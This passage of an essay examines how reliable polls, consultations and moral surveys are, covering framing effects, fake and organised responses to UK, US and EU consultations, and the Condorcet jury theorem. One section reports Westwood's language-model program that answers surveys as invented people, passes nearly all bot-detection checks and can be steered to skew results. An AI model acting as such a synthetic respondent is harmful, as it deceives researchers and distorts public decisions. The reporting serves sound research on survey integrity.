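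The game did not let players who agreed with the German commission choose equal treatment. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave some of their 2,352 British and American participants a similar forced choice and gave others a third option, to treat the people at risk equally. The forced choices closely matched the game's results. For example, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it. If the two randomly assigned groups of participants held the same views, at least 85% of people would save women when forced to choose but want cars to ignore sex (87.7 + 97.9 − 100 = 85.6). Their forced answers show how they would break a tie and are a poor guide to the rule they want cars to follow.

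In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the third option was loaded. The first two options said whom the car would "kill", but the third did not mention killing. An equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had foreseen the objection and run a second study, in which the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower on half of the questions, though some of the drop may be due to the second study's different pool of participants. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore sex and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. On obeying the law, however, 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding.

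Awad and colleagues also argued that players who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, and that if millions had done so, the age preference would have disappeared from the data. But ignoring age is hard when two groups differ only in age. A player who thinks age is irrelevant still has to choose one group, and a slight leaning repeated across many such choices adds up to a clear preference in the total.

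Their better evidence came from an optional page at the end of the game, where players could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was equal treatment. For status, this contradicted the same players' choices in the game, which had favoured the better-off. But most users still favoured the young over the old, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted them treated equally.

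Both teams found that people do not want cars to discriminate by sex or status, but their results differ on age. The slider users had just made 13 forced choices, and each slider started at the position those choices implied, which may have kept their answers close to it. The sliders also measured how much age should matter, while Bigman and Gray asked people to choose a rule. Other researchers have built voting schemes for machines from the game's forced choices, so those schemes also leave out the option of treating people equally.

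### How many answers depend on the frame

If someone's verdict on an act changes with a morally irrelevant detail, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues from experiments like these that moral judgements formed in such conditions are too unreliable to trust without independent support. Whether his conclusion follows depends on how large the effects are.

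*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis co-authored by Sinnott-Armstrong, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same options either positively or negatively, for example as lives saved or lives lost. Changing the description shifted judgments by an average of 0.50 standard deviations when different people saw the two versions. (The figure was 0.67 when the same people saw both, but it is calculated on a different scale and can't be compared with the first.) The effect appeared both in matters of life and death (0.51) and in other matters (0.43).

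These averages are probably too high, because small studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical missing results to make the pattern symmetrical, the effect fell to 0.22, which is small. Some effects of this kind disappear after such a correction. Landy and Goodwin's *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* (2015) pooled experiments on whether a bad smell or a disgusting film makes people judge more harshly, and correcting for unpublished studies reduced the effect from 0.11 to roughly zero.

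Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, defends moral judgements by estimating how many would change if the framing did. If 88% of people call an act worse in one order and 66% do so in the other, she infers that order determined the answer for 22% and made no difference for the other 78%. In the experiments that found an effect, an average of about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same, with a range from 60% to 96%. She is inclined to think that 80% is enough to give a judgement some initial credibility. She also expects everyday moral opinions to be more stable, because research outside ethics suggests that framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes. The results for philosophers with supposedly stable opinions are some evidence against that, though few of them probably cared about the boxcar scenarios as much as people care about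 abortion.

McDonald and colleagues rightly reject this calculation. Let *a* be the share of people who would say yes only under the first wording and *b* the share who would say yes only under the second. If each wording goes to a separate group, the gap between the groups' yes rates is *a* − *b*, because opposite changes cancel, but the share of people whose answer depends on the wording is *a* + *b*. In the boxcar experiment, 24% of people rated the two cases as equal in one order and 45% did in the other, a gap of 21 points. The share whose answer depended on the order could be anywhere from 21% to 69%. Demaree-Cotton's 80% is therefore the most that could have stayed the same.

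To find out whether framing changes a person's answer, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. The evidence supports that limited conclusion. Here too, people can repeat an answer because they remember giving it, or change it by chance.

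In a poll or a vote, however, the net gap *a* − *b* matters most, and it can decide the result even if Demaree-Cotton is right about individuals. Suppose that 42% of people would support a policy under any wording, 38% would oppose it under any wording, and 20% go along with the wording. Support is then 62% with a favourable question and 42% with an unfavourable one, although four people in five give the same answer to both. McDonald and colleagues' corrected effect of 0.22 would turn an even split into roughly 59 to 41, if people's attitudes follow a bell-shaped distribution. Many referendums are closer than that. A larger sample does not correct the problem, because everyone answers the same question. The Moral Machine collected forty million decisions, but they cannot show how many people would have chosen the option it left out.

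### What a split ballot can repair

A pollster can measure how much the result depends on wording by testing two wordings on random halves of a sample, and can publish both figures. Readers who saw both the 70% and 51% figures in 2013 knew more about American opinion than readers who saw only one. The pollster can also shuffle the questions so that no single order skews the total.

A split-sample test needs enough respondents to detect small differences. Gallup's half-samples of 719 and 816 could reliably detect only gaps of more than about 6 points, but a 3-point gap could swing a close vote. When two versions differ in several ways, as Gallup's do, the test measures only the combined effect of those differences. Researchers can isolate each effect by varying each feature separately, as the Moral Machine did with its nine factors.

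The test cannot detect a flaw that both versions share. If neither half can answer "it depends on the safeguards" or "treat them equally", the halves may give similar results that both misrepresent what people think. When the halves disagree, the test cannot identify the right wording, and averaging the results doesn't help much. Shuffling the boxcar cases, for example, would have shown about 35% of people rating the two as equal, which is not what people said in either order. A referendum has to put one question to everybody. Officials can try out several wordings beforehand, but they have to choose one for the ballot paper, and if the trials gave different majorities, that choice may decide the vote.

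## Who is counted, and how organised or fake answers change the result

Officials can sway a vote through the wording of the ballot paper, without changing who takes part or how votes are counted. Baum sorts manipulations by whether they act on standing (who takes part), measurement (how their views are recorded) or aggregation (how those views are combined). He also separates changes to the design of the process, meaning its rules, from its implementation, meaning what people do once the rules are in place.

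The designer of a process can give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, or draw electoral districts that favour one party. Once the rules are fixed, someone can still interfere with standing by telling opponents the wrong day to vote or, in Baum's extreme case, by killing them. They can also change the values being measured, through anything from advertising to forced assimilation. Baum lists no way of manipulating aggregation at this stage, because he counts any tampering with the tally, even by an outside hacker, as a change to the design.

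Fake answers don't fit this scheme well. Baum treats a hacker who adds votes as changing the design, but a person who sends a thousand invented replies to an open consultation hasn't hacked anything or changed any rule, because officials had agreed to accept every reply. Baum also warns that if AI systems were given standing, anyone able to copy the software could mass-produce voters. This is a closer parallel, because an open consultation in effect gives standing to every completed form, and forms are already easy to mass-produce.

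A poll can't decide which manipulations are acceptable, for the same reason that, in Baum's view, a population's values can't settle who counts. He suggests that a manipulation could instead be judged unacceptable if it breaks a collectively made law, if it makes standing, measurement or aggregation worse, or if it is wrong under an independent ethical theory. Baum imagines someone who kills the supporters of rival values so that an AI system built to follow the values of everyone alive will adopt the killer's. In a dictatorship, no collectively made law forbids this, and the count of living people's values is still accurate, so only an ethical theory from outside the process gives grounds to condemn the killing.

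Baum is right that the first decision about who counts can't rest on a vote, though later decisions can partly rest on earlier ones. An elected parliament can outlaw the impersonation of voters, and applying that law at the next election isn't circular. But we still have to ask who was allowed to elect that parliament. For example, only men had elected the parliament that gave some British women the vote in 1918.

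Governments consulting the public have had to decide whether to count the tobacco industry's views. Some political philosophers give standing to everyone a decision affects, and others to everyone who must obey it. A shopkeeper who sells vapes would qualify on either view when a government restricts vapes. Yet *Tobacco Industry Responses to Public Consultations in the UK*, by Tobacco Tactics, reports that after one British consultation the government disregarded the views of anyone linked to the tobacco industry. In a 2023 consultation, 307 responses came from people who disclosed such links. A government answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament cited an international treaty that obliges the UK to protect health policy from the industry's interests. A tobacco employee could object that this gives standing only to allies. A health minister could reply that it keeps out people with money at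 stake, and counting the remaining responses can't settle their disagreement.

### Samples that select themselves

Nobody has to exclude anyone for a count to go wrong. An opt-in sample consists of people who chose to take part, usually online and often for a small payment, and those who choose to may differ from those who don't. Suppose that a share *p* of the public supports a policy and that supporters are *r* times as likely as opponents to answer. The share of supporters among the answers is then

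*pr*/(*pr* + 1 − *p*).

If the public is evenly split and supporters are twice as likely as opponents to answer, the poll shows 67% support. That meets the two-thirds standard for consensus, even though everyone answered honestly. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would still give 67%.

Pollsters try to correct for who volunteers by weighting the answers, which helps only if the characteristics they weight by explain who volunteers. If young supporters volunteer more readily than young opponents, giving young people's answers more weight won't make up for the missing opponents. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being asked. People can still refuse, so supporters may still be overrepresented, but nobody can add themselves to the sample or enter it twice by signing up again.

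### Consultations that anyone can answer

A public consultation collects answers from whoever chooses to respond, rather than from a sample. In October 2023, the British government consulted on plans to end tobacco sales to future generations and restrict disposable vapes. The Department of Health and Social Care classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%, as fraudulent, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026). The article summarises a study in *Tobacco Control* by researchers at Edinburgh and Bath. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* reports that all but two of the responses classed as fraudulent chose the same option, against the restrictions.

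The department removed the fake responses before assessing opinion. Of the 27,921 responses left, 79.6% supported restrictions on disposable vapes. If everyone who sent a valid response answered that question, keeping the fake responses would have cut support to under 19%.

The campaign was crude enough that simple scripts could have run it, although several headlines blamed AI. The fake responses arrived at high frequency from a small cluster of internet addresses and repeated much of the same wording. The researchers could not establish who was behind them. They call the campaign the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation. In a passage quoted in Black (2026), *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, they warn that bodies with fewer resources for screening may be at greater risk. A local council consulting on vape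 shops, for example, may have nobody to check for clusters of addresses.

The department classified the responses itself, so the 76% is only as accurate as its filter. A genuine opponent who pasted a campaign's wording into the form might have looked like part of the attack. The respondents left after screening were still self-selected. If supporters of the restrictions were about four times as likely as opponents to respond, an evenly divided country would have produced the same 79.6%. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* accurately describes what "the large majority of responses" supported, but those responses don't establish what a large majority of the public supported.

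Campaigners had flooded a consultation on a much larger scale in the United States. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission invited comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies generated about 8.5 million comments for repeal, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to them. A 19-year-old college student generated 7.7 million against it under invented names. The two efforts nearly cancelled each other out by chance, but officials who wanted to know what the public thought still had to find the genuine comments.

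Fake responses are harder to define when an organiser recruits real people. In 2026, the European Commission consulted the public on stricter tobacco rules and received nearly 90,000 responses, according to the campaign site Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). The Dutch news organisations NOS and Pointer reported that the tobacco company Philip Morris had used AI to generate replies that seemed to come from ordinary citizens. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* puts the number in the hundreds, while *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) gives the investigation's figure as 30% of all responses, which would be around 27,000. The company rejected the accusation and said it was "committed to facilitating participation". It had put up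 posters with QR codes in tobacco shops. If customers scanned the codes and sent what the software drafted, those replies came from real people, who might not have made the same arguments unprompted.

EU consultations on tobacco and nicotine taxes have drawn similar suspicions. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* describes thousands of largely anonymous replies with industry arguments arriving in the final hours of one consultation, along with apparently fake submissions in the names of public health experts. A writer in The Critic replies that consumers and retailers had told each other about the tax and sometimes suggested what to write, as campaigners on every side do. The writer quotes a count in which 99.9% of the 473,461 responses to a 2021 EU consultation on corporate governance came through copy-and-paste forms set up by big campaign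 groups such as Friends of the Earth. This is a fair defence of people who shared a link, but it doesn't excuse signing a submission with someone else's name.

A template can also hide who wrote a response. Davey (2023) reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that 26% of individual vapers' responses to an Australian government consultation contained text from an industry campaign. The vapers may well have agreed with all of it, but the industry would have had to declare a conflict of interest if it had submitted the text itself.

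How much organised or fake replies matter depends on what officials do with the replies. If officials are collecting arguments, a thousand copies of one letter add nothing to the first, and it makes little difference whether people or a script sent them. If they are measuring support, they need to know the difference, because a thousand copies could come from a thousand people who agree with the letter or from one script that represents at most one person. Governments encourage confusion between these two uses when they run a consultation to gather arguments and then publish percentages.

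### How few fakes it takes

The vape campaign sent tens of thousands of fakes because it had a large majority to overcome. Reversing a close result takes far fewer. If a poll splits 510 to 490, 21 fake answers for the losing side, about 2% of the enlarged sample, put it ahead by 511 to 510. A poll of 10,000 with the same split would take 201 fakes, again about 2%, so a larger sample means more work for the attacker, but the proportion of fakes needed stays about the same.

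A supermajority rule changes the sums. If *S* of *n* respondents support a policy, the number of fake supporters *k* that lifts the share to a threshold *t* satisfies (*S* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*) = *t*, which gives

*k* = (*tn* − *S*)/(1 − *t*).

Raising support from 550 out of 1,000 to a 60% threshold takes (600 − 550)/0.4 = 125 fake supporters. If the pollster stops at 1,000 completed surveys, each fake takes a real person's place, so 112 would be enough on average.

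A higher threshold also makes it easier to block a real consensus, so anyone who sets a supermajority rule to guard against fake supporters should expect fake opponents. Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 620 out of 1,000 people support a policy, 34 fake opponents bring the share below the threshold. If 580 support it, it takes 50 fake supporters to reach the threshold.

These sums count every answer equally, but pollsters weight their data. A fake respondent who claims to belong to a group that is underrepresented in the sample may count as two or three people, while one who claims a well-represented group may count as less than one.

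### Programs that answer surveys

A synthetic respondent is a program built on a language model that answers a survey as if it were a person. Westwood (2025) built one for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* and tested it on 20 questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless people. The program answered each question as 300 invented characters, who differed in age, income, party and other traits. It passed all but 10 of the 6,000 checks (99.8%). Each completed survey cost about five cents to produce, while a typical survey might pay $1.50.

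Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses favouring the trailing candidate would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. Putting the trailing candidate ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake responses. Averaging several polls gives only limited protection. In a simulation of ten polls of a close race, adding fewer than 30 fake responses to each of five polls made a narrow lead look like a tie.

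The arithmetic would be the same if 52 paid people gave the answers instead of AI, but AI lowers the price. At five cents a survey, the 21 fake responses in the example above would cost about a dollar, if the sender could get them into the poll.

The program was also easy to steer. When Westwood told it never to be negative about China, the share of its answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%. When he told it to favour one party, its characters kept their assigned party membership but changed their answers about the president, so a pollster who checked only that the sample had the right number of Democrats and Republicans would not have detected the change.

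Even without such instructions, the program distorted answers to a question with an obvious moral side. Political scientists have asked people whether they would support an American military strike on a country, describing it to some as a democracy and to others as not. In one such survey, 50% supported a strike on the non-democracy and 41% on the democracy. The program's figures were 57% and 23%. It also guessed the study's purpose correctly about 85% of the time. Many such answers in a sample would exaggerate how much the public cares whether the target is a democracy, and the researchers would have little reason to be suspicious because they expected that result.

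Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than getting into one. Companies such as Prolific, which recruit and pay people to take surveys, keep records of each member's account, devices and past answers, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. A program would have to build a credible history and repeatedly avoid those checks. Westwood did not test whether a program could do this, and he concedes that a malicious actor would need both accounts and invitations. Most of his trials also bypassed the survey website and put the questions directly to the language model.

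Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withholds his code, which is only partly true. He writes in his manuscript that the code for generating and analysing the answers is public, and that he has withheld only the scripts that enter answers into a live survey, to prevent misuse. But an outsider would need those scripts to check whether the program works in practice.

The reply has not passed peer review. It was submitted in February 2026 to *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, and its authors posted it themselves after the journal rejected it in May. One of them works for Prolific, which has an obvious interest in the answer, and another used to advise the company. The reply's central point is still correct, and readers can check it against Westwood's own account of his method. He showed that a program can pass as a person once it is in a survey, but he did not measure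 how often programs get in.

Nobody has a good measurement of how many survey responses are generated by AI. The data company Research Defender estimates that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, but most of the fraud may have nothing to do with AI. In a 2024 study of Prolific members, 34% said they had used AI to help with written answers. These were people getting help from a chatbot, and their multiple-choice answers may have been their own. Rothschild and colleagues say that researchers can detect and reduce this kind of help with established methods. They also say that Westwood and a co-author's later estimate of contamination is probably too high because it doesn't seem to have used those methods.

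The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, checked 11,114 opt-in survey responses from November 2024 for AI-generated answers. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that about 1% of the written answers were probably AI-generated. The true share could have been higher, because the coders could recognise only a distinctive, rather formal style. The data are also nearly two years old, and the models and the number of people using them have grown since. Still, in that sample AI was a much smaller problem than people who were not really answering the questions.

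### People who don't mean their answers

Opt-in panels pay people for each survey, so some complete as many as they can without reading the questions. Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* gives an earlier Pew estimate that 4 to 7% of opt-in respondents were bogus in this sense. When few people hold a view, that many bogus answers can greatly distort the estimate of how many do. In December 2023, a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* seemed to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls this "almost certainly wrong" and points to bogus respondents as the cause. In a Pew study described in Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

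Mercer compared three ways of removing such people. The first was trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station. The second was a commercial prescreening service that checked each person's answers and device before the survey. The third was voter-file matching, which kept only those who gave a name and address that matched a national database of registered voters.

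| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average effect of answer order | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump, 2024 | 0 | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Many of the 15 questions asked about uncommon things, so almost nobody could truthfully say yes to ten of them. The second row is therefore a rough guide to how many bogus respondents remain. Trap questions and prescreening removed most of them, but matching people to the voter file raised their share. The half of the sample that refused to give a name and address was more honest, with only 3% saying yes ten times or more, compared with 12% of those who agreed. People who take a survey seriously may also care about privacy. Some bogus respondents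 gave a name and address accurate enough to match a registered voter, though Mercer notes that these may not have been their own.

The third row changes how to interpret some framing effects. When "they should not be allowed to stay in the country legally" was the first option in a question about undocumented immigrants, 43% chose it, and when it was second, 34% did. Much of this nine-point gap probably came from people clicking whatever was at the top, rather than from Americans being torn about immigration. The gap was only two points among people who had refused to give their details, and trap questions cut it to four in the whole sample. People who answer carelessly in this way can also inflate support for a policy on yes-or-no questions, since they tend to say yes. If a public is evenly split and 7% of a sample says yes to everything, the poll will show 53.5% in favour.

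Removing bad data made the election estimate worse. The unscreened sample showed Harris and Trump level, whereas Trump won by about two points, and every screen moved the estimate further towards Harris. According to Mercer, Harris supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, while bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, so the two errors partly cancelled out. In an earlier Pew study of the 2020 election, the bogus respondents favoured Biden, who had won. A pollster who judged the screens by the Harris–Trump estimate alone would have concluded that the bogus respondents improved the poll.

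### Polls without respondents

Screening respondents does not help if the pollster makes them up. In 2014, *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green reporting that a conversation with a gay canvasser lastingly increased voters' support for same-sex marriage. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow set out to build on the study, but concluded in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (2015) that LaCour had not collected the data as described. The first round of answers closely matched an older national survey, and the survey company supposedly involved said it knew nothing of the project. Green, who had not handled the data, asked for a retraction, and *Science* retracted the paper.

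The fake data was detected partly because the answers changed too little from one round to the next. Real people's answers vary, as the repeated dilemmas and kidney choices showed, and a forger who doesn't know how much they vary will tend to get it wrong. But Broockman and colleagues could see this only because the individual answers were available. If a campaign group publishes only a percentage, nobody else can make this check.

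### Whom each defence excludes

Every method of screening fake respondents out of a poll also removes some real people, and not at random. Trap questions did the least harm in Mercer's test, but they flagged people who described themselves as Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than white people. For prescreening, the gap was 19 points. Mercer thinks many of these people falsely claimed to be Hispanic, perhaps because researchers seek out Hispanic respondents. That is plausible, but he could not check who they were, so the screens may also have removed some genuine Hispanic respondents.

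Westwood's program answered every trap question correctly, so these questions may be losing their value as a defence. Harder questions would catch more programs for a while, but Westwood points out that they would also shut out people with less schooling, people answering in a second language and people who don't enjoy puzzles. In a poll on a moral question, excluding these people could shift the result as much as the fake answers did.

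Matching respondents to a voter file excludes people who aren't registered to vote and people who refuse to be identified. This may suit a campaign that wants to know how voters will vote, but it is a poor fit for a poll about how a country should treat undocumented immigrants, many of whose relatives and neighbours can't register. Checking identity documents more strictly would make it harder to run many accounts, but as Westwood notes, it raises privacy concerns on sensitive topics. For example, a doctor who has secretly helped a patient to die is unlikely to upload a passport before saying so. Someone who passes the check can also still have a program answer the survey.

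Recruiting people offline by random selection avoids much of this, because a fraudster can't volunteer. Mercer describes polls recruited this way, including Pew's own, as generally immune to bogus respondents, and Westwood says samples drawn from lists of addresses are probably safe from synthetic respondents. These polls are slower and more expensive, they miss people without a fixed address, and those who ignore the letter may differ from those who reply. Students and small charities often can't afford them, so a general move to random samples would also narrow the range of people who can ask the questions.

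A public consultation can't rely on random selection alone, because anyone may respond. Officials can ask for proof of identity, but this may deter people who could be harmed by being identified. They can also filter the responses, but this may miss a campaign less clumsy than the one in 2023. If they also need to know how many people support a policy, they can ask a random sample and read the consultation for its arguments.

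## When individual errors cancel in the aggregate result, and when they do not

People in a random sample still sometimes give answers they would reverse a week later. The American political scientists Page and Shapiro argued that this hardly matters for the total. For *The Rational Public* (1992), they gathered more than a thousand policy questions that pollsters had repeated in the same words over half a century, and found no significant change in opinion on more than half of them. They called collective preferences "quite stable" and explained this by supposing that individuals err at random, so that mistaken yeses offset mistaken noes in the total. *Public Opinion at the Macro Level* (2012) similarly argues that American politics as a whole is more rational than the average citizen's limited awareness would suggest.

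Althaus (2003) points out in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* that the argument that individual errors cancel led Page and Shapiro to expect the public's collective opinion on how many missiles nuclear deterrence requires to be as sensible as its opinion on prayer in schools. Althaus doubts this. It is easy to show that random errors leave a total steady, but harder to show that they leave it accurate, and people's errors may not be random.

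### How wavering people produce a steady total

Suppose that 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question twice, and that each answer has a 7.6% chance (the rate that fits the repeated dilemmas) of being the opposite of the person's settled view. About 140 people will give different answers the second time. But a switch to yes is as likely as a switch to no, so most switches offset each other. The typical imbalance is about √140, or 12 people, which changes the share answering yes by about 1.2 percentage points.

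With 4,000 people, about 560 would switch, but the typical imbalance would be 24 people, or 0.6 points. In general, if errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the error in the average of *n* answers has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, so quadrupling the sample halves that standard deviation. Page and Shapiro are therefore right that the total can stay steady even when individuals change their answers.

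### The pull towards one half

Random reversals don't cancel completely, though, because the larger side has more people to lose. If 600 people in 1,000 support a policy and everyone has a 7.6% chance of giving the wrong answer, about 46 supporters say no and only 30 opponents say yes. The count is then about 585. If *q* is the true share of supporters and *e* the chance of a reversal,

observed share = *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*.

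Subtracting one half from both sides gives

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*q* − ½).

With *e* at 7.6%, a majority's lead over one half shrinks by about 15%, whatever the size of the sample. A majority stays a majority as long as *e* is below one half, so this does no harm when only the larger side matters. But it can change the outcome under a supermajority rule, where a policy with 68% support would get 65% in the count and miss a two-thirds threshold.

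The effect is greatest for opinions that few people hold. If 1% of people truly accepted something and people reversed their answers 7.6% of the time, the count would show more than 8% accepting it. Gallup has recorded as few as 7% of Americans calling extramarital affairs morally acceptable, so people must reverse their answers to that question less often than that. This agrees with the kidney studies, in which people almost never changed their answers on clear cases.

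A researcher who knows *e* can correct the distortion, because *q* = (observed share − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). Few pollsters know *e*, since they would have to ask the same people the same question again to measure it.

All this assumes that supporters and opponents are equally likely to make errors. Suppose that 52% of a country supports assisted dying, but that supporters, many of whom are torn, give the opposite answer 15% of the time, while opponents, most of whom have a firm religious conviction, do so only 5% of the time. The count would show 0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.05, or 46.6%, in favour. The majority would appear as a minority even though each person's error is independent of everyone else's. Althaus likewise reports that adding random errors to people's true opinions shifts both percentages and averages.

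### Errors that people share

Larger samples don't help much if people make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to another's and 1 if everybody always errs together. A sample of *n* people then carries as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. If ρ is 0.05, then 1,000 people carry the information of about 20, because 1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.05) is 19.6. The formula never gives more than 1/ρ, so a million people would also be worth about 20. A poll of 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points.

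In an evenly divided public, even a correlation of 0.05 means that some common influence typically raises or lowers everyone's chance of saying yes by about 11 percentage points (√(0.05 × 0.25) ≈ 0.11). That influence can be the wording of the question, a week of news coverage or, as later experiments show, people's knowledge of what others have answered.

A steady series of polls gives some idea of how much such influences change over time. If common influences typically shifted the total by 2.5 points from one year to the next, ρ would be 0.0025, and no poll could provide more information than 400 independent respondents. Swings of 11 points would be obvious. But an influence that never changes, such as a loaded question repeated every May, does not show up in the series, however large it is.

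Larry Bartels tested whether voters' errors cancel in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using surveys taken after six American presidential elections. For each voter, he estimated how someone of similar background would have voted with full political information. Individuals' actual chances of voting for a candidate differed from this estimate by about 10 points on average. If the errors had been independent, they would have almost entirely cancelled among millions of voters. Instead, presidents seeking re-election did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats almost 2 points better. Combining the votes removed part of the error, but far from all of it. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes the actual choices as about halfway between fully informed ones and a coin flip.

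Althaus explains why errors caused by ignorance would not cancel. Political knowledge is scarce, and some social groups have much more of it than others. On 18 factual questions in a 1992 survey, the best-informed quarter of Americans averaged 15.6 correct answers and the least-informed quarter averaged 2.5. If the people who lack information share interests and backgrounds, their mistakes will tend to be in the same direction. Althaus compared poll results with estimates of what a fully informed public would think on issues including abortion. He concludes that polls sometimes represent something like the will of the people, but frequently don't.

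However, Miller (1996) contrasts the poor performance of individual voters with the apparently much better performance of the electorate, and sees the same contrast in other researchers' work. The two findings are compatible, because an error of 5 points in the total is smaller than an error of 10 points in each voter, but it is still enough to decide most presidential elections.

Bartels' and Althaus's methods have another weakness on moral questions, because they attribute the gap between well-informed and ill-informed people of similar background to information. People who follow politics closely may also differ in temperament or religious commitment. The surveys also tested knowledge with questions such as who was Speaker of the House, and someone who couldn't name him in 1992 might still have thought hard about abortion. The estimates are therefore decent evidence that people's departures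 from informed opinion are correlated, but weaker evidence that those departures on moral questions are mistakes.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

Page and Shapiro's argument is about whether a total faithfully reports what people want. Condorcet, writing in 1785, asked whether a majority is likely to be *correct*. His theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options, one of which is right. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one, called competence, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. For an odd number of voters *n*,

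P(majority correct) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Here *k* is the number of correct voters, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right (probability *p*³) or exactly two are (3*p*²(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 0.55, the majority is right 57.5% of the time, slightly more often than a single voter.

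Larger groups do much better, as long as voters are more often right than wrong:

| Voters | Majority correct if *p* = 0.55 | Majority correct if *p* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The reason is the same as for the steady totals. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles close to *p*, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right if *p* is above one half and almost certain to be wrong if it is below.

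A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it doesn't make their votes independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. Jurors who have never spoken to each other have still heard the same witness, and if the witness lied convincingly, they will tend to make the same mistake. Shared language, education and concepts have the same effect.

Theorists can make voters' errors independent by considering only cases with the same shared evidence and influences. Once we know that a convincing witness lied to the jury, for example, one juror's mistake is no longer evidence about another's. But most jurors are probably wrong in such cases, so their competence, or chance of voting correctly, is below one half. The more shared influences theorists hold fixed to make independence plausible, the less plausible it is that voters are competent in every case.

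Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore proposed a version of the theorem in which voters need only be competent more often than they are incompetent. Larger groups are still more reliable, but only up to the probability that the shared evidence points the right way (plus half the probability that it points neither way). Suppose each voter has a 0.55 probability of being right on 70% of questions and a 0.45 probability on the other 30%, where something misleads everybody. A vast electorate would be right on only 70% of questions, however many more people voted, even though the correlation between two voters' being right is less than 0.01. Condorcet's original theorem, applied to the average competence of 0.52, would make the same electorate practically infallible.

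### What competence could mean for a moral question

Jury theorems such as Condorcet's assume that one of the alternatives is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls their main metaphysical assumption. If moral judgements only express attitudes, Condorcet's argument fails, but Page and Shapiro's still holds, because a count can measure attitudes accurately.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem requires only that the right answer be independent of the voting procedure, the discussion and the choice of voters. A constructivist, who thinks that moral facts are in some sense made by people, can therefore use the theorem if a society settled the relevant standards before the vote, but someone who thinks that the vote itself makes a policy right cannot.

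Moral realists, who think that moral facts don't depend on what anyone believes, can draw the strongest conclusion from the theorem. People can reason, imagine themselves in someone else's position and notice when their principles conflict. If these abilities make each person even slightly more likely to be right than wrong about a moral question, a clear majority in a large population would be strong evidence of the moral truth.

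Nobody can check whether most people are more than 50% likely to be right about euthanasia. Weighing an ox shows how accurate a crowd's guesses of its weight were, but the only way to check answers about euthanasia is to compare them with other moral judgements, which may contain the same mistakes.

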